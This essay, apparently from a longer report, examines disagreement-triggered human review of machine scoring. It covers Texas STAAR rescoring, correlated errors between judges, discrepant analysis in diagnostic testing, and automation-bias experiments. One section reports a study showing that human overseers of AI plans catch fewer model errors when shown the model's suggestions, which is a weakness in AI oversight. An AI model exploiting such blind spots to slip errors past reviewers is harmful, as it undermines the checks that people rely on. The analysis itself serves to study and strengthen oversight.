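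Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said the results damaged trust in the system and that she considered two such years a pattern. At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests and moved seven students from failing to passing their English exam, which spared some of them a remedial class.

Districts choose which tests to submit, which is one reason the figures can't show that the engine gets a quarter or a third of its scores wrong. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* explains that a district pays $50 for each request that does not lead to a higher score. Districts therefore have good reason to submit only tests whose scores look too low or for which a higher score would matter most. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Texas Tribune, describes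 a district that relied on the free automatic rescoring for students one point short of a level and submitted requests for those two points short.

In Texas, rescoring also can't lower a score. Suppose a person rescores ten tests and would raise three scores, lower three, and keep four the same. Texas would raise the three, leave the other seven unchanged, and report that 30% had improved. It would report the same figure if the person had found three scores too low and none too high. So readers can't tell from the figure whether the engine is too harsh or merely inconsistent.

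In effect, Texas keeps the higher of two scores. If both readings are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, this raises the average result by about 0.56 times the standard deviation of one reading's errors, even when the original scoring was sound.

Ordinary inconsistency could account for many of the increases. In the state's random sample from spring 2024, the engine and the final human score differed on 39% to 51% of essays. If people gave higher scores to half of these essays, a rescore would raise about 20% to 25% of randomly chosen essays on any one part of the scoring guide. The comparison with 28% is loose, because the figures come from different years and a test includes several written answers, but it shows how many scores could rise without any special fault in the engine.

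Finally, a changed score does not show which reader was right. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), school districts had sued to block the publication of school ratings, partly because they considered the automated scoring unreliable, and their witnesses described the success of their rescoring requests. Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals answered that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was correct.

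The court ruled against the districts on this issue largely because they had offered no expert testimony, while the state's experts had defended the engine at length. The court did not test the engine itself. One judge would have allowed the districts to seek more evidence first. The districts had asked for data that included rescoring requests from 2021 to 2024, covering years before and after the engine was introduced. The majority thought the request was too broad.

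Newer figures make it harder to blame the engine alone. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before and 2,758 in 2024. The state raised more than 13,300 scores, and people had done the original scoring for 42% of them. Since people score only about a quarter of the answers, human scores seem to be overrepresented among those that went up. This doesn't prove the engine is more accurate than people, because Texas sends people the borderline answers, on which readers are more likely to differ, and the share of human scores among the requests isn't known.

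If all the increases came from requests, the success rate fell to about 21% as the number of requests tripled. We would expect that drop if districts submitted their strongest cases first, and it shows how much the rate depends on which cases they submit. The rate hardly changed in Dallas, where Bot Mutiny reports it as 34% of more than 5,100 tests.

The agency's defenders also have a misleading statistic. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a republished Tribune article, reports that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers. But nobody rescored the great majority of those answers, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how many scores a person would have changed.

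The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted across the state, and on 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the increase was at least four points on a ten-point scale. Close calls between neighboring scores don't usually produce differences that large. Districts may have submitted many of the essays that the software had scored as zero, and a zero can only go up. It's unclear whether these zeros explain the increases, but a breakdown by original score would help settle it.

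It is also unclear whether the rescoring is blind. The Texas Education Agency says only that requests go to human scoring. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from one of the state's regional service centers for schools, states that human scorers review the requests and may adjust the scores. "Adjust" could mean that they start from the original score, but it could equally describe a change made after a fresh reading. Scorers who see the original score might anchor on it and change it less often, while those who know only that someone has appealed might expect it to be too low.

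Some of the reported corrections did not involve the engine. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had received additional credit after a review of more than 1.6 million exams. The credit was for "text entry" answers, in which a student types a number, a word or a short phrase. Content experts had decided to accept some answers that the original rules did not cover, such as "ferst" for "first." The agency said its scoring engine had not graded any of these answers.

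Even when another reading improves a score, giving it only to some students may be unfair. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo considers programs that double-score 10% to 20% of answers and resolve the disagreements they find. In such a program, two students could write equally good answers and get different scores. One answer is double-scored, the readers give it a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. The other has a single reader and keeps a 0. Palermo, who works for the testing company Measurement Incorporated, recommends either double-scoring every answer and resolving all disagreements or adjusting scores statistically for differences between raters.

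In Texas, the extra reading can depend on whether someone will risk $50. The district took that risk for the seven students at the Dallas high school who moved from failing to passing after rescoring. The school's principal told reporters that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk the money themselves.

Palermo also suggests a more direct way to identify raters who are making mistakes. A program can mix in answers that experts have already scored and check how closely each rater's scores match the experts'. Raters would then be judged by a standard other than one another's opinions, and the program could rescore every answer handled by those who did badly, whether or not anyone had disagreed or appealed.

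## Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

If a rater and a scoring program both give a weak essay a 5, the 5 stands and no resolver sees the essay. The number of shared errors like this one limits what disagreement-triggered review can achieve, however good its resolvers are.

### The error rate after review

The arithmetic is simplest for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. A wrong result can arise in two ways. Machine and human may both be wrong, in which case they agree and nobody else looks. Or they may disagree, which means that exactly one of them is right, and the resolver picks the other. If q is the resolver's accuracy on disputed cases, the final error rate is

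E = P(both wrong) + P(disagree) × (1 − q)

Suppose the machine and the human score the same 10,000 cases and each gets 10% of them wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the human is also wrong on a tenth of the machine's 1,000 errors, so they share 100 errors. Each is wrong alone on another 900 cases, so there are 1,800 disagreements.

In practice the errors usually overlap more than this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

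P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both judges are wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 550 shared errors in 10,000 cases. Each judge is then wrong alone on 450 cases. The table adds a resolver who is right 80% of the time.

| Out of 10,000 cases | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 100 | 550 |
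| Disputed cases | 1,800 | 900 |
| Disputes the resolver gets wrong | 360 | 180 |
| Errors after review | 460 | 730 |
| Share of the machine's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 45% |

The system with correlated errors lets through 270 more errors, but a manager who looked only at the number of disputes would prefer it because it needs half as many resolvers. Better resolvers can't close the gap, because even a perfect one would leave the 550 shared errors. If the errors were unrelated, a resolver who was right only 75% of the time would leave the same number.

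Disputes can also become less frequent because the judges have become more accurate. If both judges improved until each was wrong on 5% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, there would be 950 disputes, 25 shared errors and 215 errors after review. That is nearly the same number of disputes as in the correlated system, with less than a third of the final errors. A program therefore can't tell from the number of disputes whether its judges have become more accurate or more likely to make the same errors.

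The resolver's accuracy, q, also matters, and it may fall if anchoring pulls the resolver toward the machine's answer. If q is 50%, the same as chance, 1,000 errors remain in both systems, as many as the human would have made alone.

### Where the correlation comes from

Some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that the machine and the human both get 8,000 of 10,000 cases right, and each gets half of the other 2,000 wrong. They judge separately, and their errors on the hard cases are unrelated. They still share 500 errors, and they disagree on 1,000 cases, all of them hard. A resolver who finds these cases equally hard will get half of them wrong. That leaves 1,000 errors in total, as many as either judge made alone. An accuracy of 80% on disputed cases may therefore require a resolver who is much better than the first two judges.

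Shared difficulty is only part of the explanation, at least for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and majority voting got 72% of 1,000 items right, against about 94% if their errors had been independent. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Sorting the items by difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with finer sorting. However, this measure would miss items that are easy for people but hard for language models.

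Both e-rater and the Texas engine are trained on human scores, which is another source of these errors. If the raters overvalue long essays, a program that predicts their scores well will too, and this will count as success on the usual test, which is agreement with human scores.

Gorbett and colleagues tested a narrow case of shared errors. They trained pairs of probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to tell true claims from false ones. Training the two probes on separate examples instead of the same ones lowered the correlation of their errors by 0.04 for one type of probe and made almost no difference for another. This suggests that which examples the probes were trained on probably has little effect on how often they make the same errors. But the separate examples still came from the same datasets, so the experiment can't rule out a mistake that runs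 through all the labels.

A shared rubric can have the same effect without any training. The original rules for a Texas test did not accept "ferst" for "first", so people and machines applying them correctly would all have rejected it. Researchers who use language models to classify political texts face a similar problem with their codebooks, the written instructions for sorting documents. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) examines whether the models or the codebook are at fault when several models misclassify the same document. A resolver who works from the same faulty instructions will not fix the error even if the case is sent for review.

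Models built in similar ways make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that errors are more correlated between models that share characteristics such as a developer. Errors are also more correlated between accurate models than between weak ones, so progress may not solve the problem. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

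Pairing models from different families may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, using probes to read each model's verdict. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Part of the reason is that shared errors also depend on p₁p₂, which doesn't change when the correlation falls. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a program would learn much more by measuring its own pair than by checking who built the models.

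### How much people and models overlap

For human review, the overlap between a model's errors and a person's matters most. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three online workers answered without AI help, and their votes were right on 62.5% of the questions. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been unrelated.

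People correctly answered only 37% of the questions the model got wrong, so a person's disagreement would expose little more than a third of the model's errors, plus any where the two gave different wrong answers. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and the workers were not specialists, so these rates should not be taken as typical.

People were still a better check than another model. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. But this advantage shrank when people saw the model's suggestions first. When workers chose among up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. By a rough calculation, shared errors rose from 22% of all questions to about 28%. The workers' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, so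 tracking it alone would not have revealed either change.

On other tasks, the correlation between human and machine errors varies widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.22 for the results of 43 social-science experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The higher figure probably overstates how similar the two forecasters' judgment is, because events that nobody could predict also produce shared errors. If both give such an event a 50% chance, they will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

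Byun and Wilder also tried to make GPT-5's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to reason as a contrarian cut the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the social-science experiments. No other instruction they tried turned a positive correlation negative. The contrarian version was also less accurate than the original on the experiments, so part of its independence came from additional mistakes.

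At the other extreme, errors can be almost unrelated. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two specially trained models and a majority of 48 experts judged 89 pitches for management research. Both sides were wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. The models alone were right on 32 and the experts alone on 13, so at least 45 of the 89 pitches would have gone to a resolver. Checking only disagreements would miss few shared errors beyond those expected by chance, but a program would have to review half its cases to benefit.

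When a question has more than two possible answers, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree, which gives a resolver a chance to catch the error. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they agreed on the same wrong verdict for 29 of the 51 and disagreed at least partly on the other 22. Such disagreement is less likely when one wrong answer is especially attractive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

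A program also cannot calculate the two judges' shared errors from their answers alone. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error, and a program can detect it without knowing the right answer. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong in the same way, and their answers follow the same pattern as correct answers about some other pair. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. To find the rest, someone has to check cases on which the judges agree, for instance through a random audit.

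### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers had the same problem in the 1990s when they evaluated new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The standard method, growing the bacteria in a culture, missed some infections. If the new test found an infection that the culture had missed, a simple comparison would count it as an error by the new test.

To avoid this, researchers used discrepant analysis. They retested the specimens on which the two methods disagreed, corrected the culture's result wherever the retest contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They did not retest the specimens on which the methods agreed, in effect assuming that those results were right. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the method makes a test look too accurate, even when the retest is perfect.

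The 10,000 cases from earlier show why. We can treat the machine as the new test and the human as the older one, and assume each has a true accuracy of 90%.

| How accurate the machine appears | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human, before any retest | 82% | 91% |
| Agreement after a resolver settles the disputes | 91% | 95.5% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

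When the errors are correlated, a perfect resolver finds the machine wrong in 450 of the 900 disputes. Discrepant analysis counts only those 450 as errors and treats the 550 shared errors as correct answers, so a machine that is wrong on 10% of cases appears to be wrong on 4.5%.

This doesn't require a perfect resolver. Someone who tossed a coin would also side against the machine in about 450 disputes, and the machine would still appear to be 95.5% accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration makes the same point in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. Settling disputes can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so apparent agreement can only stay the same or rise.

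In the FDA's example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect retest of the nine conflicts shows that the new test was right in eight, which raises its apparent agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients they agreed on, so the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%.

Discrepant analysis had defenders with a reasonable case. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) finds that, under the conditions of the chlamydia studies, discrepant analysis caused little bias in estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears. This bias was generally smaller than the bias from trusting the culture. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of infected people whom the test detects, were less secure. They depended heavily on whether the culture ever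 gave a false positive, because a false positive that the new test repeated would never be retested.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, take a position between the critics and defenders of discrepant analysis. They show that it always gives higher estimates than the unresolved comparison, but that either can be closer to the truth. In the table's example with unrelated errors, resolving the disagreements changes the estimate from eight points too low to one point too high. In the example with correlated errors, it increases an overestimate from one point to 5.5. The method is therefore most misleading when the two tests tend to fail on the same patients, and results from the disputed specimens can't show whether they do. The FDA holds that an unbiased estimate requires a resolver who is reliably right and who also checks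 at least some of the cases on which the tests agreed.

An AI developer would repeat the mistake by reporting how often its system matches the final answer after human review. The final answer is the system's own answer wherever the first human agreed with it, so the match rate partly compares the system's answers with themselves.

Some medical researchers still use the practice, although *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 conflicting results, failed to resolve 34, and reported that the test's agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated conflicting results, but reported the findings separately and left the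 original performance figures unchanged.

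## Whether reviewers follow the machine

A resolver who sees the machine's answer may settle a dispute by adopting it. The resolver's accuracy, q, then depends partly on the machine's, so the review is no longer an independent check. How often people do this varies greatly between experiments, partly because participants differ in expertise and partly because researchers measure it differently.

### Measuring the pull

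The weight of advice compares a person's judgment before and after seeing the machine's answer. This has a drawback, since some people would change their minds on a second look anyway, and others stick to a first answer because they have committed to it. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving different people different machine answers for the same case. Suppose that

final judgment = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

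where w is the weight of advice. If chance decides who sees which advice, the groups' own views should be equal on average, so they cancel out when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

w = (average after high advice − average after low advice) ÷ (high advice − low advice)

Another group that sees no advice shows where people would have started.

In one study, researchers altered scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Online participants rated the risk posed by 40 real defendants. One group saw scores lowered by three points, and the other saw scores raised by three points, within a range of 0 to 10. The groups' average ratings were 3.88 and 5.96. The two versions of a score differed by at most six points, so at least a third of the difference carried over into the ratings. The researchers estimated that 57% carried over on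 average.

They had also run an experiment with 225 participants and the real COMPAS scores. Participants who saw the scores predicted reoffending correctly 51.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time. The altered scores show that people do move toward the scores they see. Accuracy alone can miss this influence, because it can stay the same if following the machine causes about as many errors as it prevents.

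We can measure how far people move toward a machine's answer without knowing the right answer, but we need to know it to judge whether they should have moved. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI system. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI when judged by the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and considered 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, the gain was only 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The AI had learned from the same database's labels, so a student who copied its mistake could be marked correct if the label contained the same mistake. The new grades are imperfect too, because the three readers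 often disagreed before they conferred.

### Ratings and school grades

People might be easier to sway on matters of taste than of fact. Rhue (2019), in *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, tested this with photographs of 26 Miss America contestants. Online participants rated each woman's beauty or guessed her age, some after seeing an estimate from commercial face-analysis software.

| | Software's average | People who saw no estimate | People who saw the estimate | Share of the gap closed |
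|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty (out of 100) | 80.1 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 36% |
| Age in years | 31.6 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 59% |

Rhue concluded that the software anchored judgments of beauty but not of age. The averages don't support this contrast, because the software and the participants were only 1.6 years apart on age to begin with, which made any movement hard to detect. For beauty, Rhue also tested how far each rating was from the software's, whereas the published figures for age match a test of signed differences, in which guesses above and below the software's cancel out. The average distance from the software's age estimate fell from 6.3 years to 3.9 when participants saw it, so they were probably anchored on age too.

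Teachers can also leave a wrong score partly uncorrected, even though they have a professional interest in getting grades right. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI grader. The score was always wrong. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

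When the score was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.6 points if they thought an AI had given the score, compared with 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

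The teachers' grades were much further from the correct one than the label can explain, even though the list nearly gave them the answer. Because every teacher saw a score, the experiment can't show how much of this error came from anchoring. The label's effect seemed strongest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though some of these comparisons were uncertain.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI scores because harshness made the AI seem competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the supposed AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading the work, so they may partly have been justifying their grades.

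Without labels, teachers don't consistently side with either people or machines. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers reviewed ten pieces of student design work and chose the score they agreed with most for each. The three unlabeled scores came from a teaching assistant, an AI, and a hybrid of human and AI scoring. The teaching assistant's score was the most popular for six pieces and the AI's for the other four. A resolver who sees the competing scores but not their sources is in a similar position, though the study measured the teachers' preferences, not their accuracy.

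None of these teachers was a trained essay rater applying a testing company's scoring guide. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to come closer to real marking. Some teachers mark a handwritten script without help, and others use an AI assistant, which gives some of them systematically harsh guidance.

### Checking a machine's suggestions

Companies often pay people to correct data labels produced by a language model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves and based the errors on ones that language models had made.

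The workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. They may have missed those errors because they didn't know the right answer, rather than because they deferred to the machine. In one table, the machine's suggestion was correct but confirming it took technical knowledge. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly, and most rejected it.

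Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers accepted more wrong suggestions, which Beck and colleagues treat as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work seems to have discouraged both necessary and unnecessary corrections.

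Workers who had expressed skepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but were still more accurate overall. This advantage probably depends on how accurate the machine is. Four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong, and the same skepticism would have done more harm with a machine that was nearly always right.

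### Radiologists given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

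These results allow a rough estimate of how often the radiologists deferred. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a share *a* of cases and judges the rest with accuracy *r*. The radiologist's overall accuracy is then *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* when the suggestion is right and (1 − *a*) × *r* when it is wrong, so the difference between the two is *a*, the rate of deferring.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Estimated deference |
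|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% |

The estimate assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others and that readers were equally willing to defer to the AI on both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the results directly to practice because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high.

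In a newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a real AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone but only 39% with the AI.

If the readers had deferred at a fixed rate, this drop would imply a rate of about 45%. But that rate doesn't explain the results on 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the AI, and deferring 45% of the time would have lowered that figure to about 12%, but it rose to 39%.

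With the AI, the readers recalled fewer women, whether or not it had marked something. Marks with low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal case on which the AI displayed suspicion scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without the AI, and two did with it. Alternatively, the readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, since they all used the AI second. Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that the AI made readers search less, but the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers the AI missed.

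Experience also mattered in a test with brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers and 20 cases, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers gave the scans with false findings the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest that they are not.

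People may follow wrong advice whether or not they think it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. A resolver who sees the first human's score may therefore be anchored by it as well as by the machine's.

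Following the machine often helps. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Experiments that deliberately include many machine errors can show how people respond to those errors, but not whether the machine does more harm than good in practice.

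### Radiologists who gave the machine too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite of automation bias. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. Measured against an answer key from five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate than 86%.

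On average, the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates only 18.3% closer to the AI's and did not improve the radiologists' accuracy. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and fell when the AI was uncertain. It also rose among radiologists who had been unsure, but fell among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form,

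log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading did not already include. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, meaning the person gives the AI too little weight, and automation bias when b is larger, meaning they give it too much. The other mistake, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own even though both come from the same X-ray.

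For example, suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI has detected only the same shadow, and its evidence alone would also support odds of 4 to 1. The correct answer is still 80%, because the AI has added nothing new. Someone who treated the two as independent would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. If that person also gave the AI only half its proper weight, they would get 4 × √4, or 8 to 1, which is 89% and still too confident.

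Automation neglect alone can't make a decision worse, because the person moves in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can make it worse, because it may push someone over the threshold for a decision without new evidence. The model that best fit the radiologists' answers included both mistakes.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds automation neglect in another experiment, where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation rather than a probability. Participants also put weight on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

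These results are largely compatible with the mammography experiments. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when a suggestion was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues looked at all the AI's predictions, most of which were useful. People can give a good machine too little weight on average and still accept some of its errors. Participants in the mammography experiments also saw a single category from a system that had already made ten correct suggestions in a row, which may be easier to adopt outright than a probability.

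### What deference does to accuracy

Suppose that a resolver decides a share a of the disputed cases by adopting the machine's answer, and decides the rest without its influence. The resolver's accuracy is then

q = a × m + (1 − a) × r

where m is the machine's accuracy on disputed cases and r is the resolver's unaided accuracy on them. More deference raises q if m is greater than r and lowers it if m is smaller.

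It is easy to overestimate m because a machine that is right on 90% of all cases is usually much less accurate on the disputed ones. If the machine and the first human have the same overall error rate, each is right in half of their yes-or-no disputes, so m is 50%. A resolver who always defers to the machine because it is "90% accurate" will then be right in only half of those disputes, the same as choosing at random.

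The table shows how many errors remain after review of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, assuming the machine's errors and the first human's are unrelated. In the first example, the machine and the human are each wrong on 10% of cases, and r is 80%. In the second, the machine is wrong on 5%, the human on 15%, and r is 70%. The last column repeats the second example, except that a faulty update raises the machine's error rate to 20%.

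| Disputes decided by deference | Equally accurate (m = 50%) | Better machine (m = 77%) | After the faulty update (m = 41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 630 | 1,170 |
| Half | 730 | 565 | 1,585 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

With the better machine, deference reduces errors, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would want resolvers to defer every time. But the bottom row always equals the number of errors the machine would make by itself, because the machine's answer stands where the first human agreed with it, and a fully deferential resolver adopts it everywhere else. The program would be paying for two human judgments that never change a result.

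After the faulty update, resolvers who always defer let through all 2,000 errors, while those who judge for themselves hold the total to 1,170. Resolvers who defer could limit the damage by deferring less once the machine got worse, but only if they noticed the change. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who began with three wrong suggestions were no better at judging the next seven than workers who began with three correct ones.

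The formula assumes that resolvers are equally likely to defer whether the machine is right or wrong. Someone who defers mainly when it is right will do better than the formula predicts. Resolvers can also do worse by automatically siding with the first human. If s is the share of yes-or-no disputes they decide in this way,

q = a × m + s × (1 − m) + (1 − a − s) × r

With the better machine, a resolver who sides with the human on half the disputes and judges the rest independently is right about 46% of the time, and 1,065 errors remain. Deferring to the human may be the greater danger in programs like the one in the British screening study, where arbitrators sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

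### Which remedies suit a resolver

The most direct remedy is for resolvers to judge the case before they see the machine's answer. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people did worse on the questions a model got wrong if they saw its suggestions first.

The effect is less clear when people see the AI's answer after giving their own and may then revise theirs. In Baltay and colleagues' study, students who had the AI always judged before seeing its answer. No group saw the answer from the start, so we can't tell whether judging first made students less likely to follow it. The first judgment is still on record, so a program can use it as the resolver's vote or compare it with the final one to estimate how often resolvers defer.

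This works even if resolvers know that a dispute exists. But a resolver who knows that two essay scores were far apart might choose a middle score to be safe. A program could prevent this by mixing undisputed essays into the resolver's queue. If it chose them at random, the extra readings would also serve as an audit.

Hiding only the source of each score is a weaker measure. It would remove the effect of the AI label that Goulas and colleagues found, but reviewers could still anchor on the scores.

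Another idea is to give reviewers more evidence without a verdict. Agarwal and colleagues found that the patient's clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers, while the AI's predictions did not significantly improve them. The equivalent for a resolver might be a highlighted essay passage that bears on the dispute, without a score. But the clinical history was new information, while a highlighted passage only directs attention to something the resolver already has. The choice of passage could also hint at the machine's verdict.

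Withholding the verdict can have side effects. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions and 62% when the system withheld those predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. Withholding them increased false negatives among clinicians who had not used AI before. Perhaps they took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong, as Taib's readers may have done. A resolver is less likely to make this mistake, because the dispute itself is a warning.

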